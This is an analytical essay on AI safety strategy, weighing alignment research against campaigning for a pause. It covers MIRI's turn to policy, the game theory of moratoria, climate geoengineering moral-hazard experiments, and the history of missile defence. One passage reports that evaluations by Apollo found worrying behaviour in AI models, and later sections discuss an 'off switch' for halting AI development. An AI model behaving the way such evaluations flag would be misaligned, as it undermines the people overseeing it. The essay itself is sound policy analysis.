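A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, who started there in 2018, also testified that the company used alignment work to calm people. In a comment on *What just happened?*, they said the company guided researchers who were asked about existential risk to dismiss it as science fiction, and to say that its AI would be safe by design because it had a team of experts working on the problem. They said changing this took months of internal argument, and blamed middle layers of the organisation that lacked the technical knowledge to see the danger, but added that things steadily improved.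 This is one person's recollection, but it fits the head of CeSIA's observation of trust in the companies among policymakers.

On this evidence, mainstream work has more power to mislead than moonshots do, because more decision-makers depend on it. Its claims are also easier to check. A test can fail, and in OpenAI's case a failure stopped a launch, while a programme with a distant goal may go for years without producing a result that could count against it. How much mainstream work should reassure an official therefore depends on details that rarely come up in legislative debate. The number of models a government institute has tested doesn't show what the tests found, how often they miss a fault, or whether anyone would have stopped a release because of them.

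## The case that policy should come before any technical hope

Moonshots and mainstream alignment work both need time that nobody has secured. People who put policy first therefore think both are distractions while companies remain free to build superintelligent AI as soon as they can.

Their argument has four steps. Companies set the deadline, since researchers have to solve alignment before somebody builds an AI that nobody can control. No technical plan is likely to meet that deadline. Only governments can move it, because a researcher who resigns in protest barely slows the work, and a company that stops alone lets its rivals catch up. Lastly, the effort and hope put into technical plans delay government action. The first three steps make a case for campaigning, but a field could campaign and do research at the same time, so the charge that research is a distraction depends on the last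 step.

### MIRI's change of strategy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) came to this view after focusing on alignment for about twenty years. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would mean greater morality. He came to think this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, and from 2017 on a programme that involved more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote that this programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

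In January 2024 MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications were likely to take priority over research. MIRI wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public and politicians had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than it expected. An article by Yudkowsky in *Time*, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, had been the magazine's most-visited page for a week. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast was that artificial general intelligence would arrive in nine years.

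Bourgon called such policy efforts "very unlikely to save us", but chose them because every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to work. A worldwide halt fits the description of a moonshot, except that it isn't research, and defenders of long shots would recognise his reason for backing it. Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, summed up the new objective as "Shut it Down". The institute kept some alignment research, but a member of its communications team said in a comment on a forum post by Roko that there was much less of it than before.

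MIRI's judgment that its own programme failed deserves weight, since research institutes rarely admit this about their main project. It is weaker evidence about other people's projects. MIRI also believes that most of the field works on topics with little bearing on the core difficulties, but researchers who find alignment tractable dispute this.

MIRI's history gives some support to the last step of the argument. By Bourgon's account, MIRI had until recently put much more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement, and it aimed its outreach mostly at technical people. It turned to politicians as its hope in a technical solution faded, but politicians had also become more interested in AI risk. In 2023 the majority leader of the US Senate opened a forum on AI by asking those present how likely they thought doomsday was, which MIRI would not have predicted at the start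 of that year. Because the two changes happened together, nobody can tell how much MIRI's earlier hopes had held back its campaigning.

One staff member dissented in the announcement itself, arguing that MIRI's longer-term advantage lay in research. The staff member thought regulators most needed stronger technical arguments and a scientific way to write safety standards based on measurements. A harsher commenter predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would succeed in dissuading people from technical work.

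### What plain advocacy has achieved

Alfour offers his own campaign as evidence that politicians were ready to listen. Experts had warned him that extinction and binding regulation were too far outside respectable opinion to raise with politicians. In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, he reports that ControlAI has briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and that 112 backed its campaign in little more than a year. He concludes that persuading lawmakers is easier than getting their attention, informing them, and finding something each of them can do.

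A critic commenting on the essay counted about 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the 112 politicians. The others sat in the Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish assemblies. The critic looked up five of the MPs and found that only one, Ben Lake, had spoken about superintelligence. Another commenter said that signing a vague statement is different from passing a law that stops companies from making a lot of money. The head of CeSIA, which does similar work, was nonetheless impressed. Alfour has good evidence that the experts misjudged what politicians would listen to, but doesn't yet have good evidence that listening leads to laws.

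Lake's speech also counts against the idea that research delays political action. The critic noted that Lake talked at length about experiments in which Apollo, an organisation that tests AI models, had found worrying behaviour. Alfour lists evals among the projects that draw people away from honest advocacy, but Lake, an MP, used their results as evidence.

PauseAI UK is one of the few groups that do this kind of campaigning. It proposed a parliamentary debate on AI safety for December 2025, helped organise it and drafted some of the speeches. According to *AI Safety Needs a Different Kind of Movement*, almost no major safety organisation has worked on activism or coalition-building. If so, one more campaigner may achieve more than one more researcher because campaigning is neglected. Defenders of moonshots make the same argument for moonshots.

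In an essay with Connor Leahy, Alfour also accused safety advocates of misleading the public. They criticise people who privately think AI progress should stop but more loudly endorse responsible scaling policies, under which a company commits to adding safeguards as its models become more capable. As a result, Leahy and Alfour kept hearing that theirs was a minority view and that there was an acceptable way to continue AI development. A commenter replied that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more feasible, as long as they don't deny wanting $20. That seems right, but it doesn't defend advocates who hide their first preference.

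Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group Pause AI US, is as severe about researchers who join AI companies. *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry* reports that when Joe Carlsmith, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, announced that he was going to Anthropic, she called him a "sellout" and his long explanation "grade A cope". Carlsmith had written that the technology such companies build has a significant chance of destroying humanity's future, and her complaint was that he had found a way to live with that danger.

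### What the time would be for

A temporary pause needs a way to end, and most of the candidates have to come from research. Campaigners largely accept this. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Elmore argued that developers cannot control what they are building, and need time to learn how to control it and how to tell whether each further step is safe. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI hopes for a halt long enough for the world to find "some realistic path forward". Yudkowsky and Soares, two of the leading advocates of a halt, are counting on a moonshot to end it. They think humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of intelligence, and should first enhance human minds, for instance by uploading, so that smarter people can solve the problem.

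An invented example shows how much the pause and the research depend on each other. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a long pause, and that alignment research succeeds 40 per cent of the time with a pause and 5 per cent of the time without one. The overall chance of success is

0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 5 = 8.5 per cent.

Doubling the chance of a pause from 10 to 20 per cent raises the overall odds of success to 12 per cent. If researchers could do nothing useful with the extra time, the odds would be 5 per cent with or without a pause. Preparatory work that raised the odds of success given a pause from 40 to 60 per cent would add 2 points to the overall odds when the chance of a pause is 10 per cent, and 4 points when it is 20. Success in either effort makes the other more valuable, which is a reason to do both at once. This reasoning would not apply to a permanent ban, though governments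 would have to enforce it for ever.

One commenter on MIRI's announcement made a similar case for uploading. The commenter argued that if a pause is likely to be short or fragile, the field should start training researchers now so that they are ready to use the pause, but that an indefinite pause would leave time to build the field from scratch. Others made the familiar objection that uploading would come too late.

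It is also uncertain how much time would be enough. On another forum, one participant guessed that even a hundred years of building and shaping the field would give about a 25 per cent chance of solving alignment. Another was much more hopeful, and thought that twenty years of spending on AI safety came to less than one year's budget at CERN, the particle physics laboratory.

### Rivals and inspectors

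Opponents of a moratorium say that if one country stops, another will race ahead. *The Selfish Moratorium*, which summarises a 2026 paper by Roussel and colleagues, uses game theory to argue that racing is not always in a country's interest. As an invented example, suppose that building superintelligence first is worth 100 to a country and losing control of the AI is worth −1,000 to everybody. If the chance of losing control is 20 per cent, racing against a rival that has paused is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120, which is worse than the 0 the country would get if both paused.

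But if the rival races, pausing is worth −240 and racing with an even chance of winning is worth −180, so the country should race too. Each should pause only if it is confident that the other will. When the chance of losing control is below about 9 per cent, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

That confidence requires inspection, and provable safety could help if Ammann is right that rivals could use formal proofs to check each other's compliance. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, points to research on nuclear inspections using zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a claim is true without revealing anything else. An inspector might confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning its design. MIRI's own second-best policy also needs design work. It is an "off switch", the legal and technical means to halt AI development if governments later decide they must. The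 treaty depends on this work, so a campaigner can hardly call it a distraction.

Like Ngo, Nielsen thinks mainstream work has helped speed up AI, but he doubts that policy is enough either. He argues that societies controlled fire through building materials, fire codes and surveillance, rather than by making matches safe. By 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on these measures. He thinks governance would be only a small part of the equivalent effort for AI.

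### Whether campaigning could backfire

In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Ben Landau-Taylor argues that the politics of slowing AI "cannot possibly work". He points out that warnings about superintelligence have already inspired people to try to build it. DeepMind's first investor was a MIRI donor who met the company's founder at a MIRI event, and OpenAI's founders drew explicitly on Yudkowsky's arguments. He expects that once campaigners convince the US government that AI will decide humanity's future, it will take over the research for military purposes, probably with the same researchers.

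He also thinks delay could make matters worse, because American institutions are in decline. If the critical moment comes in 2032 instead of 2027, a less competent government may have to handle it. He thinks only Yudkowsky's plan to wait for enhanced human minds follows from its premises, but he considers it hopeless in practice. Even on wildly optimistic assumptions, he allows 25 years to develop the technology and 25 more for the enhanced people to grow up and start work, so a worldwide ban would have to last half a century.

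His history is a serious warning, but it doesn't fully support his prediction. Governments built nuclear weapons and later signed treaties to limit them, and Nielsen says conferences led by a physicist who had left the bomb project helped bring those treaties about. The argument from institutional decline also leaves out that many campaigners want time for research, and technical knowledge tends to accumulate even when governments get worse. A commenter on *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* found the most ambitious plans laughably unlikely, but still thought slower progress worthwhile because it would leave time to learn from accidents short of catastrophe.

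*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay written when GPT-4 was among the strongest models, argues that a pause would never gain enough international backing, so advocates would have to choose between pausing with too few countries and giving up. It also argues that a pause would hold back alignment research by confining it to weaker models, though several commenters disputed this. If the essay's political forecast is right, research is the remaining option. In the earlier example, raising the chance of success without a pause from 5 to 6 per cent would add 0.9 points to the overall chance of success. To do as much good, a campaign would have to make a pause about 2.6 points more likely.

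Political forecasts can go out of date quickly, though. Nielsen argues that a disaster caused by AI would radically change what is realistic, and wants ideas ready for that moment. Campaigners would also have to guard against capture. *Existential AI Safety Needs an Effective Social Movement* warns that AI companies could set up a sham body to regulate themselves and win a place on the panel that decides which research a treaty allows. They could then ban everyone else's work and continue their own, perhaps as "AI alignment research". Technical hope would then weaken a treaty that governments had already signed.

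### Moonshot advocates who campaign

Tegmark is a clear counterexample to the claim that technical hope displaces political effort in the people who hold it. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Later that year he and Omohundro published their plan for provably safe systems. In October 2025 the institute organised a statement, quoted in *Pause Advocacy*, that demanded "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Tegmark's research supports his campaign, because a proof of safety might help persuade scientists that superintelligence can be developed safely.

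Yudkowsky and Soares also want both a moratorium and enhanced human minds. One participant in the discussion of MIRI's announcement preferred a moratorium to uploading, and uploading to AI built with present methods, but wanted work on a moratorium and uploading to proceed together. These people are unusually alarmed, and they may have campaigned because they thought their technical plans needed more time. A minister or investor who hears only that somebody is working on proofs could react differently.

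When researchers do keep quiet about policy, their employers may be a bigger reason than their technical hopes. In the discussion of *Safety Researchers Should Take Public Stance*, a commenter who appears to work at an AI company said that people in such companies tend to be less blunt than they should be. The commenter called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless" and said that a sane civilisation would not permit it.

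## Whether promised climate fixes weaken support for cutting emissions

Campaigners for an AI pause believe that hope in technical plans delays government action, but their evidence is mostly anecdotal. Climate researchers have run experiments to test a similar belief, that people who hear about a technology to undo global warming will lose interest in cutting emissions.

Two kinds of technology raise this fear. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space. Its best-known form, stratospheric aerosol injection, would put reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, imitating the cooling effect of a volcanic eruption. It might be quick and cheap, but it would leave the greenhouse gases in place, and scientists are unsure how it would affect the ozone layer and local weather. Carbon dioxide removal would take the gas out of the air, for instance with new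 forests or machines. Most advocates of either technology want it alongside emission cuts, so the worry is that people who hear about it will treat it as a replacement.

### A good policy that looks like a bad one

Suppose a policy costs 10 and cuts the chance of a loss of 100 by 20 percentage points. On its own it is worth 20, but like the pause in the earlier example it helps only if a later fix fails. When the fix has a 10 per cent chance, the policy is worth

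0.9 × 20 = 18

and a government that adopts it gains 8 after paying for it. A minister who believes that the fix has a 60 per cent chance values the policy at 0.4 × 20 = 8, which is less than it costs. She skips it and forgoes a net gain of 8.

A smaller misjudgment would do no harm. If the minister put the chance at 40 per cent, four times the true figure, she would value the policy at 12 and still adopt it. In this example, her decision changes only if she puts the chance above 50 per cent.

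People who learn that scientists are considering spraying acid into the sky may also conclude that climate change is worse than they thought. Researchers call this reaction a clarion call. Suppose one such person gives the fix a 20 per cent chance of working, but now believes that the policy would cut the chance of the loss by 25 percentage points instead of 20. She values the policy at 0.8 × 25 = 20, as before. An experimenter would record no change in her support, although she had become both more hopeful about a fix and more worried about climate change.

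Most of them call the first reaction moral hazard, but Merk and Wagner (2023) point out that the term is a misnomer, at least in its strict economic sense. Unlike an insured driver, a voter who wrongly counts on geoengineering bears the loss. Strict moral hazard is more likely in a company or government that can leave the damage to other people.

### What people do when they hear of a fix

*Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (Merk et al., 2016) reports the first experiment to measure behaviour, which took place in Germany in the spring of 2015. The researchers gave each participant €10 to keep or to spend on carbon offsets. Each €1 offset paid for a cut of 50 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Everyone first read a text about climate change. One group also read about the risks and benefits of aerosol injection, and another read extra material on future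 warming, so the researchers could separate the effect of the topic from that of a longer text.

People who read about aerosols bought 4.59 offsets on average, compared with 4.00 in the group with the basic text and 4.22 in the group with the longer one. These differences could be due to chance. After the researchers adjusted for education, attitudes and other characteristics, the aerosol group bought about 0.8 more offsets than the basic group, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. Even people who thought aerosols would work did not buy fewer offsets.

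When asked directly, 42 per cent of the people who had read about aerosols said that doing so had made them more alarmed about climate change, and 3 per cent said it had made them less alarmed. But people whose alarm had not changed also bought more offsets. Merk and colleagues suspect that participants were paying to avoid a future where somebody uses aerosols. People who opposed even laboratory research did buy more, which fits that explanation, but so did people with no objection to the research.

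The rise in support depends on the statistical adjustment, which is open to criticism. Merk and colleagues adjusted for answers to some questions they asked only after participants had read the texts, such as whether offsets are effective. If reading about aerosols changed those answers, adjusting for them could bias a comparison that random assignment had made fair. Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025) make this criticism in *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*. Merk and colleagues also excluded 604 of the 1,262 people who finished, most of them because they went too fast to have read the material. So their experiment gives stronger evidence that support did not collapse than that it grew.

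The same criticism applies to the experiment in *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?* (Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues, 2021). In it, 1,571 American adults said how they would vote on a carbon tax starting at $15 a ton, which would cost the average person about $10 a month. Half of them first read a summary of solar geoengineering. Support was 3.2 points higher in that half, which was not statistically significant, but the adjusted difference of 3.5 points was. Nearly all of the rise came from people with egalitarian or communitarian views. Among egalitarians, support was 86.1 per cent with the summary and 79.8 per cent without it, while among people with hierarchical views it was about 46 per cent either way. Nobody had to pay the tax. The control group read nothing in place of the summary, so a reminder of climate change might have had the same effect.

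Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, tried to avoid these weaknesses. They thought earlier results conflicted partly because no single study had hidden its purpose, controlled for the effect of merely mentioning climate change, and measured real behaviour. They recruited 2,500 American adults for a study of "current topics" and kept the 2,284 who passed checks on their attention and understanding. Everyone read a text on abortion, one on gene editing, and a third on either solar geoengineering, ordinary ways of cutting emissions, or racism. Participants earned up to 30 pence by answering questions about the texts, and could keep the money or give it to one of a choice of charities, including one that worked on climate change. The researchers also recorded who clicked on a climate petition.

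| Experiment | Measure | Without the geoengineering text | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merk and colleagues | Offsets bought, out of 10 | 4.00 | 4.59 |
| Cherry and colleagues | Would vote for a carbon tax | 65.5% | 68.7% |
| Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo | Gave to the climate charity | 14.8% | 15.4% |
| Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo | Clicked on the climate petition | 15.8% | 15.3% |
| Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo | Support for a carbon tax, from 1 to 5 | 3.80 | 3.71 |

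None of the unadjusted differences in the table is statistically significant, but that alone is weak evidence of no effect, because an experiment can miss a real one. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo therefore ran equivalence tests to see whether the data rule out any effect larger than a chosen size. They ruled out a change of more than 5 percentage points in the share of people who gave to the climate charity, and more than 6 points in the share who clicked on the petition. These limits are loose. Only about 15 per cent gave to the climate charity, so a fall of 4 points would count as negligible by this test even though it would mean losing more than a quarter of the donors.

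In the earlier example of 50 researchers, the moonshot lost its advantage if talk of it made a pause 4.5 points less likely, or just one point less likely when the moonshot's odds were 1 per cent. In the carbon tax experiment, the margin of error around the 3.2-point difference runs from a fall of roughly 1.4 points to a rise of nearly 8. If support for a carbon tax is a fair stand-in for support for a pause, a fall of 4.5 points looks implausible, but a fall of one point does not. A one-point fall in support also need not make a proposal one point less likely to be adopted, since it would defeat a proposal at 50.5 per cent and make no difference to one at 65.

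In April 2024, Antoan and colleagues surveyed 2,509 Americans about their climate beliefs and their support for climate policies. Some first read about aerosol injection, some about replacing fossil fuels, some about both and some about neither. About 70 per cent of those who read about aerosols later recognised the technique as one that some experts find promising, compared with 20 per cent of the others, so the information was new to many. Average support across eight climate policies did not change significantly. But those who read about aerosols became less inclined to think that technology would solve global warming without large emission cuts, by 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers vary). They became more inclined, by about 0.2 standard deviations, to think that delay would force people to use unproven technologies with harmful consequences. Both changes are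 the opposite of what a critic who expects false reassurance would predict.

In the largest test, Merk and Wagner showed about 340,000 people on Facebook appeals for a big American environmental charity. Compared with ordinary climate appeals, those mentioning solar geoengineering or carbon removal neither attracted nor deterred supporters, except when the messengers and framings were extreme.

### When the description oversells

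That exception matters for moonshots because the charge against them concerns exaggerated claims. In an earlier experiment by Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues, which Antoan and colleagues summarise, Americans' support for cutting emissions fell when they read a highly optimistic account of geoengineering, which suggested that "we wouldn't have to do much more", but not when they read a more moderate account of the same technology. Antoan and colleagues wrote their own text to be balanced, and Merk's group described risks as well as benefits. Most of the reassuring results therefore come from studies that described a fix fairly.

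Carbon removal may comfort people more easily than solar geoengineering because it sounds less dangerous. In 2017 Kimberly Wolske of the University of Chicago and three colleagues surveyed 984 American adults, some of whom had read about ways of removing carbon. Those who read about removal in general, machines that capture carbon from the air, or burning plants for energy and storing the carbon saw climate change as less of a threat. Reading about reforestation did not reduce the perceived threat. People who saw less of a threat were less willing to support climate policy. According to a University of Chicago account of the work, the link held across the political spectrum but was especially strong among conservatives.

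This effect was indirect, so it could occur without a fall in total support. In a hypothetical example, a text might lower support for a policy by 2 points by calming some readers, and raise it by 2 points by reminding others of the problem. The calming effect would be real, but total support would not change. Wolske and her colleagues found that in some cases a positive direct effect partly offset the indirect loss.

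The same four researchers later tested whether the calming effect persists when people also read about the consequences of climate change, such as heat waves and floods. CLOSUP's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy*, from a policy centre at the University of Michigan, calls the results of the two experiments mixed. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo count the study among those that found no moral hazard. The 2017 result may therefore depend on people reading about the remedy without being reminded of the problem, as a busy official might when reading about a moonshot in a briefing note.

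### Games in which others may slacken

Surveys record people's own views, but climate policy also depends on what each party expects the others to do. Economists study these expectations by having groups play games for money. In *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (2022), Andrews, Delton and Kline had groups try to prevent a simulated climate disaster. One player, the policymaker, decided whether to use geoengineering, and the others, the citizens, decided how much to contribute to ordinary mitigation. Citizens kept contributing when the policymaker used geoengineering. But policymakers expected them to contribute less, so they left it unused, even though everyone would have been better off with it.

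The players in this game lost out because they feared complacency that did not occur. A funder who rejected research on provable safety for fear that ministers would become complacent could be making the same mistake. However, the citizens in the game knew that a disaster was coming and what their contributions were for, and most voters know less than that about AI.

The same researchers also ran a game in which players in groups of four could each spend 20 tokens to save another group from disaster. A player could contribute the tokens directly, or take an even chance of turning them into 40 or losing them. When the other group needed 80 tokens, four direct contributions were enough. When it needed 120, only gambling could save it, and even if all four players gambled, at least three had to win, which happens about 31 per cent of the time. Players mostly contributed directly at the lower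 targets and moved towards the gamble at the higher ones. They took a long shot when nothing safer would work, as defenders of moonshots recommend, but they knew the exact odds, which nobody knows for an alignment moonshot.

Cherry and colleagues (2022), in *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, designed a game to imitate negotiations among countries with different interests. Players invested more in mitigation, on average, when they had the option of solar geoengineering. Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026) found a limit to this result in *Climate Intervention and Mitigation*, where they varied how well geoengineering worked and how certain its effects were. Geoengineering still generally increased cooperation, but mitigation fell significantly as the technology became more effective and less uncertain. Players who stood to benefit most from geoengineering tended to cut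 back on mitigation, while those it might harm invested more so that the group would rely on geoengineering less.

This is the clearest experimental evidence that a promised fix can deter action, and it fits the worked example's prediction. Players cut back when the fix really was likely to help them, so some of the reduction may have been sensible from their own point of view, but it still harmed players who were vulnerable to side-effects. A fix can deter action in this way even if nobody holds a false belief, as long as members of the group gain and lose different amounts.

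### Governments and companies

None of these experiments studied ministers or companies, and Merk and colleagues say their results do not affect the argument that policymakers or interest groups might do less to cut emissions. There are reasons to expect a larger effect among these groups. Survey participants read one balanced page and answer within the hour, while governments hear from advisers and lobbyists for decades and can write a future technology into their plans.

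Under a net-zero target, the promise of carbon removal could lead to smaller emissions cuts without anybody becoming complacent, because a country can keep emitting as much carbon as it removes. In an invented example, a country that emits 100 million tonnes a year draws up two plans. The first reduces emissions to 5 million tonnes and removes the same amount from the air. The second reduces them to 30 million and removes 30 million. Both reach net zero on paper. If removal delivers only a third of what the planners expect, the first plan leaves net emissions of about 3 million tonnes a year and the second leaves 20 million. The difference would not show up in an opinion poll, because the public could support climate policy just as strongly under either plan.

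Whether the promise of removal deterred any cuts depends on what the government would have done without it. If the government would have adopted the first plan, the promise reduced cuts by 25 million tonnes a year. If it would have refused to set any target because the last cuts were too expensive, the promise helped bring about a plan that cuts 70 million tonnes.

A worldwide estimate requires the same kind of guess. One approach multiplies the removal that governments count on by the share that replaces cuts, and then by the share that never arrives. Suppose governments count on 100 billion tonnes over the century and 60 per cent never arrives. If half of the expected removal replaces cuts, 30 billion tonnes of cuts are lost and never made up by removal. If a tenth does, the loss is 6 billion. The researchers in the German experiment measured an effect by counting the offsets people bought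 in randomly assigned groups. A figure such as 30 billion tonnes is modelled, and its most important input is the share of removal that governments substitute for cuts, which nobody can observe and which therefore has to be assumed.

Companies may have the strongest incentive to promote a distant fix. Take the policy that costs 10 and cuts the chance of a loss of 100 by 20 points, and suppose that one company would pay the whole cost but suffer only 5 of the loss. On average, the policy would save the company at most 1, so the company is better off without it whether or not it believes a fix will arrive. If it can raise the minister's estimate of the chance of a fix from 10 per cent to 60, she will drop the policy. Surveys of what companies or the public believe would miss this problem, because the company gains from the delay while only the minister has to believe in the fix.

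Rivalry between governments may have the opposite effect. Cherry and colleagues cite game-theoretic models in which a credible threat of future geoengineering gives self-interested countries a reason to cut emissions sooner and form meaningful agreements. A country that expects to suffer from its neighbour's aerosols can make their use less likely by helping to limit warming. The vulnerable players in the 2026 game did this. These models and games show that the effect is possible, but not how often real governments respond this way.

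### What could carry over to AI

The results of the 2026 game fit the charge against moonshots badly. If people reduce their efforts most when a fix looks effective and certain, then a programme whose backers admit that it will probably fail should weaken other efforts very little. Mainstream alignment work, which officials already cite and which regularly produces good results, would weaken them more. A moonshot would have a comparable effect only if someone removed the odds from its description, as the adviser did in the invented briefing note.

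That briefing note most closely resembles the optimistic account of geoengineering that weakened support. The effect of that account suggests that advocates can reduce the risk by stating the odds and describing the danger alongside the remedy. Wagner and Zizzamia (2022), in *Green Moral Hazards*, go further and advise opponents of geoengineering to use the subject to draw attention to the environmental problem. A campaigner for a pause could do the same with brain emulation. A minister who learns that serious researchers have considered copying human minds, because they do not trust other ways of controlling AI, might well become more alarmed.

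People might react differently to provable safety than to aerosol injection. Many people dislike the idea of aerosol injection, and the researchers think this may be why hearing about it did not make them less worried. The phrase "mathematical proof" is unlikely to frighten people. If the comparison holds, brain emulation is closer to aerosols, and provable safety is closer to carbon removal, where there is some evidence that a clean-sounding remedy makes the threat seem smaller. This is a conjecture based on a handful of surveys about climate, not AI.

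Voters in these experiments also started with opinions about climate change, and many already supported action. They could weigh a message about a remedy against what they knew. Many lawmakers know little about the risks of advanced AI, and for some of them a hopeful account of a solution could be the first thing they hear about the problem. It might therefore have a larger effect on their support for action, in either direction.

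The most important difference lies in what happens after a fix fails. If carbon removal disappoints, the world is warmer than it should be but governments can still cut emissions. If a government relies on an alignment plan and the plan fails when somebody builds a superintelligent AI, there may be no later opportunity to regulate. The example of the policy that costs 10 can include this. Suppose first that the government can adopt the policy after the fix has failed, at the same cost, but for only three-quarters of the benefit, or 15. With a 10 per cent chance that the fix works, waiting is worth

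0.9 × (15 − 10) = 4.5

compared with 8 for acting now, so the wrong decision costs 3.5. Without a second chance, waiting is worth nothing and the wrong decision costs the full 8.

A second chance also makes waiting more reasonable. A government that can act later should wait if the fix has more than a one-in-three chance of working, while one that cannot should wait only if the chance is above one in two. It therefore takes a larger exaggeration to mislead a government that knows it has only one chance. The danger is a minister who treats AI like climate change and assumes she can regulate later. If she believes an alignment plan has a 40 per cent chance of working, she will wait. If the true chance is 10 per cent and she cannot regulate later, she loses the full 8.

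## Past technical promises that delayed policy, and some that did not

None of the climate experiments studied governments, but history records how governments responded to technical promises about nuclear war, smoking, fuel and waste.

### The technological fix

Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an American nuclear research centre, coined the term "technological fix" in 1965. As Johnston (2018) recounts in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, Weinberg wrote to a presidential adviser two days after the Watts riots in Los Angeles. He suggested air-conditioning slum housing because he had noticed that riots seemed to come in hot weather. He soon put the cost at $40 million for about 150,000 homes. He admitted the idea might sound cynical, but he hoped it would make riots less likely for long enough for "more profound social changes" to improve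 matters permanently.

Weinberg's general argument in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966) was that social problems exist because many people behave in harmful ways, and that a technological fix avoids the slow process of persuading each of them to change. Safer cars protect people who insist on driving drunk, and an intrauterine device requires one decision where a contraceptive pill requires one every day. He thought fixes were incomplete, tended to replace one problem with another, and would never replace social reform, but he saw great merit in their ability to "buy time".

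A safer car buys time as soon as someone drives it, but a promised fix buys none until it arrives. Weinberg had little doubt that huge nuclear-powered plants would be desalinating seawater on dry coasts within ten to twenty years. Large desalination plants were built around the Persian Gulf, but they ran on oil and gas, and the very cheap nuclear energy he expected never came. A government that had neglected water conservation because of his forecast would have lost years it could have spent conserving.

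He also noticed that a proposed solution can draw attention to a problem, an effect that critics of technical promises tend to leave out. He doubted that Americans would have worried nearly as much about a future energy shortage if nuclear power had not offered a neat solution. The clarion call in climate research is similar, except that the remedy draws attention by alarming people. Historians have been more critical of technical fixes. Thomas Hughes, whom Johnston quotes, concluded that most of them "leave us in a fix", and Johnston, writing in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* (2018), notes that some critics treat reliance on fixes as evidence of failed government policy.

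### Missile defence and the Reykjavik summit

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on ways to destroy nuclear missiles in flight. In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (Reagan 1983), he asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He warned that this would probably take decades and might not be finished by the end of the century. In the meantime he would maintain the nuclear deterrent, keep to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences, and continue to negotiate arms cuts. This was candid, but he gave no test for judging whether the programme had failed.

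In 1983, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating over nuclear arms, and a popular movement wanted both countries to freeze their arsenals. The introduction to an online edition of Reagan's *Address to the Nation on Defense and National Security* (1983) credits the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) with dissuading many Americans from supporting the freeze. Critics of moonshots fear this effect, although other events, such as the reopening of arms talks in 1985, may also have calmed the public. By the end of the century, SDI had cost more than $60 billion and produced no operable system.

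The promise of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) had its clearest effect on policy at Reykjavik on 12 October 1986. According to the US State Department's *Reykjavik (Reagan-Gorbachev) Summit 4th session* (1986), Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed that both countries halve their strategic weapons within five years and eliminate the rest by the end of 1996. During those ten years, neither would withdraw from the ABM Treaty, and both would confine tests of space-based defences to laboratories. Reagan accepted the ten-year period but wanted to continue whatever testing the treaty permitted, which the two governments interpreted differently. He told Gorbachev that the United States might never build SDI, because it might cost too much, but that he had promised Americans not to give it up. Gorbachev replied that people at home would call him a fool if he allowed testing in space, and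 they parted without an agreement.

It is unclear how much the laboratory limit would have hindered the programme. A study by the American Physical Society, published in *Physics Today* (1987), estimated that an informed decision on lasers and similar weapons would need at least a decade of intensive research. If so, ten years in the laboratory would have delayed deployment very little. But Reagan argued at the summit that researchers eventually have to test their work outdoors, and Gregory Canavan, a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, thought the study too pessimistic. In *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study* (1987), he criticised it on ten technical points and its chairmen answered each one. Reagan also had a political reason to refuse the limit, as he believed Congress would not pay for a programme under it (Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media).

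The superpowers signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles in December 1987 and START, which reduced strategic weapons, in 1991. SDI can't account for all of that delay. Blanton and Savranskaya, in *Reykjavik*, report that within three weeks of the summit Gorbachev was willing to allow tests in the air and at ground sites, though not in space. The Americans declined to discuss it and withdrew their own offer to ban ballistic missiles. The American military's objections to inspections then held up START for years. They add that Reagan was the only person in Washington serious about abandoning nuclear deterrence, so the agreement might have collapsed even if he had agreed to confine SDI tests to the laboratory.

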